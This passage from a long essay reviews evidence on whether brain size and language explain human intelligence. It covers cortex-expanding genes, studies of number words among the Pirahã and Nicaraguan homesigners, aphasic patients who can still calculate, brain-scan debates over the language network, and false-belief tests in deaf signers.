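A modern human with 1,350 cubic centimetres gets about 60, a Neanderthal with 1,500 gets 68, and *Homo floresiensis* gets 14. If size were enough, Neanderthals should have been at least our equals. Perhaps they were, but their small, scattered groups kept them from building on what they invented. Or perhaps brain volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Skulls can't show which explanation is right. Anneline Pinson and colleagues (2022) found that the modern human version of a gene called TKTL1 produces more neurons in the developing frontal cortex than the Neanderthal version.

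The long delays between larger brains and civilisation are a greater difficulty. *Homo erectus* had a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's and made similar handaxes for over a million years. Brains had reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed or built a city. A larger brain therefore did not produce civilisation by itself. Cantlon and Piantadosi can accept this, because they think greater capacity lets people learn more, but culture has to supply things worth learning. But then brain size explains why humans could build a civilisation, but not why they did so when they did.

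### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Growing a much larger cortex may have needed little genetic change. Neurons come from progenitor cells that first multiply by dividing in two, so one extra round of division doubles the number of progenitors and roughly doubles the number of neurons they can produce. Going from 6 billion cortical neurons to 16 billion takes log₂(16/6), or about 1.4, extra rounds. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in when genes are active could have had this effect by prolonging growth before birth.

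Geneticists have found several genes that affect this process and exist in working form only in the human line. ARHGAP11B began as a partial copy of an older gene about 5 million years ago, and a later change to one letter of its DNA gave it a new function. In 2015, Marta Florio and colleagues put it into mouse embryos. The embryos produced more progenitors, and some developed folds in the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues found that marmoset fetuses with the gene grew a larger, more folded cortex. They ended the experiment before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how such a marmoset would behave. Adult mice with the gene have done better than ordinary mice on some memory tests.

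Another family of genes, NOTCH2NL, keeps progenitors multiplying for longer before they turn into neurons. Two teams reported this in 2018 using human and mouse cells. People who lack the stretch of DNA containing these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, although that stretch also contains other genes.

Neanderthals had both ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, so neither explains a change that happened only in *Homo sapiens*. Several genes contributed at different times, so the cortex seems to have grown in a series of steps rather than through a single mutation.

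### How size and language could both be necessary

A gradual increase in brain size could still have had a sudden result. Herculano-Houzel suggests that adding neurons might bring a large gain once a brain's capacity to process information passes some critical point. The capacity needed to learn a full language is a good candidate for such a point. Suppose a child must hold five words in mind at once to work out how phrases fit together. Children who can hold only three or four would learn plenty of words and a few fixed combinations, much as trained apes do. A slightly larger capacity would let them learn the grammar, and with it they could form an unlimited number of sentences.

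Language would then increase the capacity that made it possible. Somebody who knows the word "aunt" doesn't have to think "the sister of a parent" each time, which leaves room to think about something else. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that words help apes in the same way but help people far more, because people can store so many words and use them to define new ones. On this view, human intelligence required both a large brain and language. A chimpanzee raised among speakers lacks the capacity to learn their language, and a large-brained human ancestor with no language to learn would have had unused capacity.

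There may not have been a sharp threshold in brain size for language. Five hundred words are useful even with hardly any grammar, and children pass through many intermediate stages before they speak in full sentences. If human ancestors did the same, each increase in brain size would have brought a somewhat better language, and ability would have climbed steadily. The threshold idea also complicates the argument about AI, because the last biological step before language could have been small even though the total change was large. The same small step in a brain the size of a chimpanzee's would have achieved very little.

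## What could language add to a mind?

A brain large enough to learn a language might gain nothing from it except a way to talk to other people. In *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, Lupyan and Zettersten argue that experience with words helps to form a child's categories, whereas the usual view is that children attach words to categories they already have. Psychologists and philosophers who broadly agree with them have proposed several ways language could improve thinking, with much better evidence for some than for others.

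### Names for features

Having a name for a feature may make it easier to learn any category that depends on it. *Finding categories through words* (Zettersten and Lupyan, 2020) tested this by asking 50 people to sort circles into two boxes and telling them after each attempt whether they were right. Every circle had three coloured segments, and the colour of one segment always showed which box was correct. Half the people saw colours that are easy to name, such as blue and orange, while the others saw colours that are harder to name, such as a dull mustard and a greyish pink.

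The colours came from an online survey in which more than 130,000 people had typed in names for what they saw. If N people name a colour and nᵢ of them give the i-th name, a measure of how far they agree is

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1).

D is the chance that two answers picked at random are the same. If six people out of ten answer "red" and four answer "pink", D is 42/90, or 0.47. If those four each give a different name, D falls to 30/90, or 0.33. The easy colours in the experiment scored about 0.65 or more, and the hard ones less than 0.13.

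Over 24 attempts, people with the easy-to-name colours got 84 per cent right and people with the hard ones 68 per cent. Blue and orange are also easier to tell apart than mustard and pink, so Zettersten and Lupyan repeated the test with red and brown as the decisive colours. Red and brown are more alike than the mustard and the pink, yet people still did better with them, by 83 per cent to 75. In another experiment, one group saw shapes that looked like a duck or a camel, and a second group saw the same shapes rotated so that they didn't look like anything in particular. The first group got 72 per cent right and the second 64. Rotating a shape doesn't make it more complex, so complexity can't explain the difference.

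However, a shape that looks like a duck is also more meaningful, which might help even a person who never thinks of the word. When Zettersten and Lupyan gave people a mild verbal task to do at the same time, easy names helped as much as before. The task may have been too mild to stop people naming things in their heads, or learning the names years earlier may have trained them to see certain colours as distinct kinds. Zettersten and colleagues (2023) found that nameable features also help young children, but only about half as much as they help adults. The children who knew more of the unusual colour words did better with the unusual colours, although children with large vocabularies may just be good learners.

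Words may also work better than other reminders. Lupyan and Bergen describe an experiment in which people recognised a picture of a dog faster after hearing "dog" than after hearing a bark. The same was true of imaginary musical instruments, whose names and sounds people had learned equally well beforehand. Lupyan and Bergen think this is because a bark comes from a particular dog at a particular moment, while the word applies to all dogs and so brings to mind what they have in common.

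### Words for relations

Chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens could match a pair of identical shoes to a pair of identical apples. Young children seem to need similar help. Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner reported in 2014 that children under four failed this kind of task. Telling the children the right answers at the start made no difference, but two kinds of experience with words for the relations did help.

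An earlier experiment by Mary Jo Rattermann and Gentner shows how the words may help. A three-year-old and an experimenter each had a row of three objects, arranged by size. The experimenter hid a sticker under an object in her own row while the child watched, and the child then had to look under the object in the same position in the other row. The middle object in one row was deliberately identical to an end object in the other, and the children tended to choose the lookalike. With detailed, interesting objects, they were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When the experimenter called the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", the children were right nearly four-fifths of the time.

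Jeffrey Loewenstein and Gentner later found that children who had heard "top", "middle" and "bottom" during a similar task still had an advantage some days later, when nobody used the words. This suggests that the words did more than tell the children which game the adult wanted to play. Christie and Gentner (2011) therefore treat language as a source of tools that children pick up as they develop, and reject the more extreme idea that it is a permanent lens through which people see the world.

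Children can also use a relation before they can pass these tests. Caren Walker and Alison Gopnik showed toddlers between 18 and 30 months old that some pairs of blocks made a toy play music. The two blocks had to be the same for one group and different for another, and the toddlers worked out the rule and chose a new pair that fit it. So children probably don't get the idea of sameness from words, although words may help them apply it when the objects are distracting.

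### Joining what separate systems know

Elizabeth Spelke has made the stronger claim that language lets people have thoughts that no animal without it can have. She thinks infants and other animals have several separate systems of knowledge, such as one for the shape of their surroundings and another for objects, and that these systems share little information. A phrase such as "left of the blue wall" combines information from two of them.

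The evidence came from an experiment in which Linda Hermer-Vazquez and Spelke hid a toy in one corner of a small rectangular room while a toddler watched, then turned the toddler around until it lost its bearings. In a plain rectangular room, each corner looks like the one diagonally opposite, so the toddler can do no better than search those two equally. Painting one short wall blue makes it possible to tell them apart. The toddlers ignored the blue wall and kept searching both corners, as rats had done in similar experiments, while adults used the wall to find the right one.

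In 1999 Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Alla Katsnelson tested adults who had to repeat a recorded passage aloud as they heard it. These adults searched both corners equally, much like toddlers. Adults who clapped along to a rhythm instead still used the blue wall. It looked as if people needed their language system to combine a colour with a direction.

Later experiments did not support this. In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe got the original result only when people did not know what the task would be. Adults given clear instructions used the coloured wall even while repeating speech. A spatial task without words interfered at least as much as the verbal one, and in a larger room neither task interfered. Toddlers also use a coloured wall if the room is bigger, and monkeys, chicks and fish use one in comparable tests. An animal can therefore combine the two kinds of information without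 words.

The words "left" and "right" may still help children use the blue wall when it is easy to overlook. Children start to use the wall in the small room at about the age when they begin to use those words correctly, though some other change at that age could equally explain both skills.

### Talking to oneself

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children learn to guide themselves by adopting the guidance adults give them in speech. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) summarises the stages. An adult first helps a child by directing its attention or suggesting a plan. The child then gives itself similar guidance aloud. This private speech becomes shorter and quieter until it is silent inner speech.

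Experiments with adults suggest that such speech has some effect. Lupyan and Daniel Swingley asked people to search for everyday objects among pictures, sometimes while saying the object's name. Saying the name made the search faster when the picture was a typical example of the word, but slower when it wasn't. In other studies, people alternated between two tasks, such as adding and subtracting, down a list of numbers. Switching took much longer when they had to repeat an irrelevant word aloud, which kept them from silently reminding themselves what to do. Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake found that the size of this effect depended on the kind of cue on the page. People seem to use inner speech here to remind themselves what to do next, and a written sign can partly replace it.

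Dennett gave speech a much larger role. The brain has billions of neurons working at the same time and no central processor, but in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he proposed that learned habits of speech make it behave like a computer that takes one step after another. He compared this to a virtual machine, a program that makes one kind of computer behave like another. People can only say one word at a time, so someone who talks to herself produces a single sequence in which each thought can prompt the next.

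He also suggested how the habit might have begun. An early human asks for help when nobody is around, hears the question and finds that he can answer it. One part of his brain has information that another part needs, but the two are poorly connected, so the question travels out through his mouth and back in through his ears. Later generations learn to leave out the sound. This matters for the comparison with software because, as Colas and colleagues explain, if Dennett is right, a slight change in the brain could have made possible a large reorganisation through learning.

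The proposal is hard to test because it concerns a whole style of thinking. Some control over the order of actions must also be older than speech, since an animal can't run in two directions at once. Another difficulty is that some people say they have little or no inner speech. Johanne Nedergaard and Lupyan reported in 2024 that such people were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but switched between tasks about as well as others. Dennett could answer that they learned the serial habit from ordinary speech and no longer need words to keep it up, like Clark's chess player who stopped needing to warn herself about her queen.

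### Telling instead of training

At a school in Surat Thani, in southern Thailand, trainers teach macaques to pick coconuts. A trainer first coaxes the monkey to touch a coconut, then rewards it for starting to spin one, and continues in small steps for months. A well-trained monkey can gather up to 1,500 coconuts a day. People will never climb as well, but they can understand what to do within seconds of being told. Lupyan and Bergen use this contrast to argue that animals are trainable, while humans from about the age of two are also programmable, because a few words can prepare a person for a new task.

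Adults find it very easy to press one button when two pictures are the same and another when they differ, if an experimenter tells them the rule. In experiments by Edward Wasserman and colleagues, adults had to discover the rule by trial and error, as animals do, and many never did. All of them had known the words "same" and "different" since childhood, so knowing a word is sometimes not enough to make a person think of using it.

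Instructions are therefore probably part of why people learn rules faster than other animals, as Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge. But instructions work only if the listener already knows the words, which take years to learn. Lupyan and Bergen also accept that people could learn by imitation to pick coconuts or cross a road. Speech is most useful for correcting a specific mistake, as when a violin teacher tells a pupil to press more lightly, because watching the teacher doesn't show the pupil which detail matters.

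### Exact number

Number words are the best-studied case of words that might change what people can think. Like infants and many animals, people can keep track of up to three or four things exactly and can estimate the size of larger collections. Errors in these estimates grow with the size of the collection. Someone whose estimates are typically off by 15 per cent will be off by about half an object for a set of four and by three for a set of 20. People therefore need more than these two abilities to tell 19 from 20.

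*Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (Spelke, 2017) describes a disagreement over where this extra ability comes from. Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman think evolution supplied a system of natural numbers. Susan Carey thinks cultures invented it and children construct it for themselves as they learn to count. Spelke proposes that children discover the numbers by learning the grammar of their language, especially the rules for phrases about quantities.

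The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon asked them to match a row of objects with another row of the same number. Hawks reports in *Understanding numbers as cognitive technology* that they did this reliably for up to seven or eight objects as long as they could see them all. When they had to remember the objects briefly, they managed two or three, and their accuracy fell quickly beyond that.

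Gordon thought Pirahã had words for "one" and "two". *Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) found that it has no exact word even for "one". When Frank and colleagues repeated the matching tasks, the Pirahã matched large visible sets perfectly but still made mistakes when they had to rely on memory. The researchers concluded that number words are an invention for keeping track of exact amounts from one time or place to another, and that they don't change how people represent quantity.

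English speakers provide some support for this. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) found that English speakers matched objects much as the Pirahã do when the experimenters kept them from counting. If number words had permanently changed how English speakers perceived quantities, they should still have done better than the Pirahã. They seem to need the words during the task.

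Not everyone accepted the result for visible sets. According to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene expressed disbelief and Spelke said the experiment might have been biased. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora then tested Pirahã speakers again and found that they could not consistently match more than three objects, even in plain view. Everett and Madora suspected that the people in the earlier study had done better because Madora had once tried to teach number words in their village. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* compares the three studies and concludes that language helps people recognise exact quantities above three. All three studies found that the Pirahã have trouble with hidden sets.

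Evidence from other peoples is also mixed. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which lack words for large exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne on tasks that did not require counting words, apparently by remembering how the objects were arranged. But among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, people could match sets exactly only up to about the highest number they could count to aloud. Reports about number vocabularies also need checking. Earlier researchers had reported that Awetý, another Amazonian language, had five or ten number terms, but *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared system of 20.

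The Pirahã also have little use for exact numbers in daily life, so their culture could explain their results just as well as their language. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, therefore studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua. These homesigners could not hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language, so they communicated with gestures of their own. But they had paid jobs in a society that uses numbers all the time. All four recognised coins and notes and could compare their values. Three did better than chance on every test with money, such as comparing nine 10-unit coins with a 100-unit note.

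When money wasn't involved, they were much less exact. One of them, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. When they saw cards with up to three items, they always held up the right number of fingers, but with more than three they were right 44 per cent of the time, even when they could take as long as they liked. In six other tasks they had to copy a number of things, such as discs on a table or knocks on their fist, and they got 33 per cent right when the number was above three. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school got 91 per cent right, and two deaf users of American Sign Language got 94 per cent, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the difference.

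The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. In one test, the experimenter put objects in a box and held up the matching number of fingers. She then stirred the objects, took one out, or changed the set in some other way. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97 per cent of the time when the number stayed the same, and never when it changed. When it changed, they usually adjusted their answer in the right direction. They knew the number had changed but had no reliable way to work out the new one.

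They sometimes kept track of objects in front of them by using one finger for each. But none did this when counting knocks, where it would have helped most. They had part of a counting system but not the rule that makes it general, which is that every number has a next one, exactly one larger.

Four people are a very small sample, and they lacked a whole language, not only its number words. Spaepen and colleagues acknowledge that grammar or some other part of language could be responsible, or that tally marks or an abacus might have served as well as words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* also casts some doubt on the assumption that small numbers are independent of language. It reports that deaf children who were exposed to their first language late did worse with sets of one to three.

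Number words don't seem to create the idea that a collection has an exact size, since the homesigners had that idea without them. The words provide a procedure for finding the size and a way to remember it. But people may get the idea of a number sequence that never ends only by learning to count, since neither the homesigners nor the Pirahã showed any sign of it.

### What language makes possible and what it makes easier

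If any creature can do something without words, language only makes it easier. Fish can combine a colour with a direction, and toddlers can act on whether two things are the same, so neither ability requires words. Learning a category whose features have no name doesn't require them either. Remembering that a box held exactly 19 objects does require a symbol or tally, but not necessarily a word.

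Language does let people learn about things they could never experience. People who have been blind from birth know that the sky is usually blue, and that purple is more like blue than like green. As Lupyan and Bergen point out, they could have learned this only from what other people say. Language clearly adds something here, but it is other people's knowledge, which fits the cultural version at least as well as the cognitive-tool version.

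In practice, though, making something easier can matter as much as making it possible. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) observe in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that very few people, if any, could invent number words, yet children readily learn them along with the rest of their language. A vocabulary contains thousands of such inventions, more than anyone could make alone in a lifetime. But people had to invent these words first, and children take years to learn them. If most of the benefit of language comes from learning such words, it should have grown gradually with the vocabulary, and the first speakers would have had only a small part of it.

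## Can people think without language?

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people can lose language without losing the ability to think, and that the brain areas that process sentences are not always active when people reason. Both claims, which draw on two decades of brain scans and studies of patients, challenge the view that people do much of their reasoning in words.

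### Finding the language network

Researchers can find a person's language network with a short test in a brain scanner. The person reads or hears ordinary sentences, then strings of made-up words such as "u blunker o stowlaf". Both involve much the same seeing or hearing, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so the areas that respond more strongly to them probably process language. These areas lie in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and they are active both when people understand language and when they produce it. Their exact position varies, so researchers map them in each person separately.

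Lists of real words that don't form a sentence produce an intermediate response. Fedorenko and colleagues infer that the language network handles both the meanings of words and how words fit together. If thinking relies on language, it should rely on this network.

In the scanner, the language network responds very little when the same person does arithmetic, solves logic problems, reads computer code or answers questions about what somebody else believes. In MIT News' *What is language for?*, Fedorenko calls it "basically silent" during all sorts of thinking. Arithmetic, logic and code activate the multiple-demand network, a set of areas that responds to many kinds of difficult task. Damage to this network makes people worse at solving unfamiliar problems. It does not respond to sentences or to social reasoning, and a third network handles thoughts about other people's minds.

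Some earlier studies found that Broca's area, which textbooks treat as a centre of language, was active during calculation. Parts of the multiple-demand network lie very close to the language network, so the two are easy to confuse in a study that doesn't map each person's brain.

The language network does respond to at least one nonverbal task. Anna Ivanova and colleagues found in 2021 that pictures of events activate it, though less than sentences describing the same events. But people whose language network was badly damaged judged the pictures as well as anyone else. A brain area can therefore be active during a task that people could do without it, so researchers have to study people with brain damage to find out which areas a task requires.

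### Three men who could calculate

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. All three had lived for at least three years with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. None could put together a new sentence. When they heard "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man, they did no better than guessing.

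| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding who did what in a spoken sentence | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Addition | 19/20 | 16/20 | 20/20 |
| Subtraction | 19/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Multiplication | 19/20 | 13/20 | 17/20 |
| Division | 19/20 | 11/20 | 16/20 |
| Subtraction in both orders, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 | 40/40 | 35/40 | 37/40 |
| Calculations with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

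Varley and her colleagues chose some of these problems because they resemble grammar. The order of the numbers matters in 13 − 59, as the order of the nouns matters in the sentence about the lion. Brackets put one expression inside another, as grammar does with phrases. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The men made 52 mistakes on these problems, but only seven came from ignoring the brackets.

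They could also apply a rule over and over. They were asked for a number between 1 and 2, then repeatedly for a bigger one still below 2. S.A. answered correctly every time, and P.R. did so 19 times out of 30.

Other patients have kept other kinds of reasoning. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe grammatical problems who could still reason about causes. He also understood that someone who had not looked inside a familiar container would expect it to hold its usual contents, even though he himself knew it held something else. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient* describes another patient, PH, who had trouble with sentences about beliefs, such as "she thinks that the box is empty". PH was still almost perfect on tests of what one person believes, and did equally well on a wordless test of what one person believes about another's belief.

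In *Science without grammar*, Varley (2002) asks whether people with severe aphasia can form, test and revise hypotheses as scientists do. Fedorenko and colleagues cite her work as evidence that such people can. They also cite a patient who, during attacks of aphasia, could plan and follow instructions given without words.

These are strong results, because a single person who can do something without grammar proves that grammar isn't necessary for it. But the three people who calculated without grammar could still match most single words to pictures, and they read and wrote numerals perfectly. S.A. and S.O. often got number words wrong, so they were probably not calculating in words, but all three still had a system of symbols for exact numbers.

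They may also be unusual. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add fairly well but was severely impaired at multiplication and division. When a subtraction required borrowing, she subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, as children often do. For 52 − 38, she would have written 6 in the units column.

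*Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* suggests another explanation, that calculation may move to new brain areas as patients recover. The scans of healthy people make this less likely, since their language networks also show little activity during arithmetic.

### Fluent people who reason badly

Fedorenko and colleagues also cite people whose thinking is impaired but whose language is largely preserved. They say people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, which both cause intellectual disability, can process words and sentence structure almost normally. Schizophrenia can disturb reasoning while leaving language intact. After brain damage, some people speak fluently but struggle to solve problems, and Baldo and Dronkers (2006) mention patients who could no longer do arithmetic though their language was relatively well preserved.

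This makes it very unlikely that language and reasoning are the same ability. It is weaker evidence against the cognitive-tool version, because a tool can be useful without being enough by itself. Dennett and Clark never claimed that words would make any brain a good reasoner.

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages seem designed for conversation. Listeners find it harder to connect related words that are far apart. If neighbouring words are counted as 1 apart, the distances between all the words that depend on each other in "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas" add up to 13 in English. The total is 15 with Japanese word order, and 20 and 22 with two other possible orders that few languages use.

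Chomsky has argued that language is for thought rather than communication, because so many words and sentences are ambiguous, which seems strange in a means of communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out whatever the listener already knows. Ambiguity is harder to explain if language is for private thought, since people are seldom unsure what they themselves mean. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether people also came to use language for thought once they had it.

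### Two objections to the brain scans

Some neuroscientists doubt that there is a separate language network. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, say that the standard test is circular because researchers define the network by its response to sentences and then conclude that it specialises in language. They also object that averaging over thousands of points in the brain, and over many linguistic processes, hides activity elsewhere. In their view, the supposed language areas are hubs that work with changing sets of regions throughout the brain. Reading isolated sentences in a scanner is also unlike talking to somebody. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Tamar Regev published a reply in the same journal.

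The charge of circularity doesn't affect the most important finding. Choosing areas because they respond to sentences does not guarantee that they will stay quiet during arithmetic, but they do. The objection about averaging is more serious. If some language processing happens outside the network, a quiet network does not prove that no language is involved. However, the patients' results don't depend on where the network's boundaries are. They could still calculate after their grammar had failed, whichever part of the brain normally handles it.

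Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten accept that adults process language in dedicated brain areas, but deny that this makes thought independent of language. They argue that a skill becomes more specialised in the brain as people become expert at it. Vision has its own areas too, yet hearing a word can help someone see a picture that would otherwise be invisible to them, so language can influence a process in another part of the brain.

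They also cite studies in which people with aphasia reasoned badly. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2015) found deficits on supposedly non-verbal reasoning tests. In a 1987 study, people with aphasia had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in being red.

Fedorenko and colleagues' general answer to findings of this kind is that the language areas are close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a stroke often damages both. A group of patients who do badly on average is therefore weaker evidence than one patient who does well. But this only defends the claim that language is not necessary for thinking. People with aphasia might still be slower or less reliable at some kinds of reasoning because they can't use words to help, and a few patients who reason well cannot rule this out.

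Tasks in a scanner are usually short, so the experiments also leave out the long trains of thought that Darwin and Dennett believed require words.

### Learning with language and then losing it

All of these patients learned to talk as children, and they learned arithmetic from people who explained it to them. Varley and colleagues say of their own results that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics, even if adults can then do without them.

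Fedorenko and colleagues accept that teaching children words for relations can help them with some reasoning tasks, and that growing up without a language harms many aspects of thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning. They doubt that children ever think in language, however, because the language network is already separate from the reasoning networks by about age four. But most four-year-olds have been talking for more than two years. Fedorenko and colleagues list it as an open question what happens in the brain between six months and three years, when it is very hard to get a child to lie still in a scanner.

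They also point out that babies and many animals solve problems without words. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, thinks there is a limit to this. She finds no good evidence that animals or children too young to talk reason "the toy is under the left cup or the right cup, it isn't under the left, so it's under the right". If she is right, this basic form of logic could depend on learning a language, even though adults can keep it after losing their language. It could also just develop at about the same age.

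### False beliefs in Nicaragua

The best evidence about development comes from deaf people who had no full language to learn as children. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a growing centre for special education in Managua brought many deaf Nicaraguan children together for the first time. They created a sign language as they communicated with one another. Children who arrived later learned it from them and made it richer, so the younger signers grew up with a more developed language than the older ones.

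Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared these groups in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009). Scientific American describes their test, which used a series of pictures and hardly any language. A boy leaves the room, and another boy moves his toy. The participant then chooses which of two pictures comes next, one showing the first boy looking where he left the toy and the other showing him looking where it is now.

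The younger signers did much better, even though the older ones had more life experience. When Pyers returned two years later, some of the older signers had improved at both the language and the test, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The social mind language and other human tricks*. Their improvement is hard to explain by anything fixed in childhood, and it suggests that learning the language helped, or at least that the two skills improve together.

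In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four adult homesigners. In one task, each was shown plates of one, two and four cookies, chose the plate of four as the best, and then discovered that those cookies were fake. They then had to predict which plate a newcomer would choose, with a small payment for a correct prediction. In another task, they discovered that a matchbox contained a key and had to predict whether a newcomer would match the box with a candle or a padlock.

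None of the homesigners passed either test. They consistently predicted that the newcomer would act on facts that only the homesigners knew. But they did as well as the other groups at working out what somebody sitting opposite could see, so they did not fail because of a general difficulty in understanding the experimenter.

The other groups did not do especially well either. Of six signers from the oldest group in Managua, three passed the cookie test and one passed the matchbox test. Of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, four passed the cookie test and three passed the matchbox test. If the homesigners had the same 50 per cent chance of passing the cookie test as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail it about one time in 16. The result is suggestive, but four people are too few to prove that homesigners could not have passed.

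Five of the six signers had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier, and they had not improved since. This is somewhat at odds with the progress that Pyers and Senghas saw over two years. Gagne and Coppola suggest that the older signers had too few words for mental states, such as "know" and "believe".

### Top, middle and bottom

Researchers have found a similar pattern in tests of spatial reasoning. Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, studied deaf children in Istanbul whose parents had not exposed them to sign language. Five of them described short films with gestures. They often showed something moving to or from a place, but only 3 per cent of their gesture sentences showed where one thing ended up in relation to another. Hearing children did so in 28 per cent of their sentences.

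The researchers then used two boxes, each with three shelves. A child saw the experimenter hide a winning card on one shelf of the first box and had to find the winning card on the same shelf of the second. Thirteen hearing children chose correctly 74 per cent of the time and 13 homesigners 45 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Nobody used words such as "top" or "middle" during the test. The homesigners were on average eight months older, and the researchers had matched the two groups on a different spatial task, so the homesigners were not behind in everything.

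These children were only about five and might have caught up later, but some evidence from adults suggests that the difference can last. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, found that older signers in Managua described locations less consistently than younger ones and were worse at finding a hidden object after becoming disoriented.

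Adults with severe aphasia can still find their way around, and several have passed false-belief tests. People who had little or no language as children have more trouble with both. This is what one would expect if language helps people develop these abilities but they don't use it to exercise them.

### Missing language or missing conversation?

A child who has no language also misses what other people would have told them. Nobody explains to the child why an aunt is angry, or that a brother is looking in the wrong cupboard because he doesn't know the biscuits have moved. Many deaf children without a language also miss years of education, because school is where most deaf children first meet other signers.

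Gagne and Coppola included the unschooled Spanish speakers to separate the effects of language from those of schooling. Half of these adults passed the test with the cookies, so people can learn to predict false beliefs without going to school. The other half failed even though they grew up with a full language, so schooling or a wider circle of acquaintances may also help.

The effects of language are much harder to separate from those of conversation, because nobody learns a language without other people to talk to. Comparing deaf children with each other helps a little. Morgan and Kegl note in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* that deaf people who learn a language late do worse on false-belief tests than deaf people who had one early, so deafness alone can't explain the lower scores.

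*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children's scores on false-belief tests depend on both their vocabulary and how well they understand sentences such as "he thinks that the toy is in the box", even when the tests use almost no language. This suggests that a particular kind of grammar matters, but children who understand such sentences have probably also heard or seen more conversations about what people think, which could also explain their scores. Siegal and colleagues (2001), in *Mind over grammar*, argue that knowing grammar is not enough to explain deaf children's reasoning. PH had lost this kind of grammar and still passed false-belief tests, which is evidence that adults don't need it.

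Not every study finds that learning to sign early helps. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes one in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people on advanced tests of reasoning about mental states, whatever age they had learned to sign. However, the tests were probably written, so they may have measured reading ability. The study also included too few people who had signed from birth to draw firm conclusions about them.

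### Helen Keller's memory

People who believe that thought depends on language often mention Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. *Language and Thought* (Gleitman and Papafragou, 2005) cites her account of realizing that her teacher's sign meant "water". Keller wrote in 1955 that this realization set off thought processes that had been completely absent until then.

This was one woman's memory of something that had happened nearly 70 years earlier. Anyone would find it hard to remember accurately what their mind was like before they had words, and harder still after a lifetime of describing it in words. Keller had also been exposed to language early on, since she could see and hear until an illness at 19 months. By that age, most children understand many words and say a few.

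Helen Keller's earlier autobiography makes her later claim hard to believe. Before her teacher arrived, she would ask for bread by pretending to cut and butter slices. If she wanted ice cream for dinner, she imitated turning the handle of the freezer and shivered. A child who does this is thinking of something that isn't in front of her and has worked out how to tell somebody else. Learning the word "water" changed her life by giving her access to other people's knowledge and company, but it can't have been the beginning of her thinking.

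### Where this leaves the language hypothesis

Some human thought almost certainly takes place without language. Adults who can't understand a simple sentence can still calculate, reason about causes and work out what other people believe.

The genetic version could still be true, but only if Merge is more general than grammar. Varley and colleagues offer two explanations for how their patients kept the structure of arithmetic while losing the structure of sentences. Arithmetic and language may have separate mechanisms, in which case a mutation that supplied one would not necessarily have supplied the other. Or they may share one mechanism, which brain damage had cut off from words but not from numbers. A defender of Merge would prefer the second explanation, but the shared mechanism would have to lie outside the language network, which responds to the structure of sentences but not to arithmetic.

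Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, defends the older view that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. He argues from aesthetics and from Chomsky's theory, so he doesn't explain how the patients managed.

The cognitive-tool version can no longer include the claim that adults depend on words for reasoning in general. It can still include the claims that learning a language helps build abilities that later work without it, and that words remain useful for long or difficult trains of thought. The evidence from deaf people who learned a language late fits these remaining claims fairly well, though the samples are small and the conversations these people missed could explain much of it.

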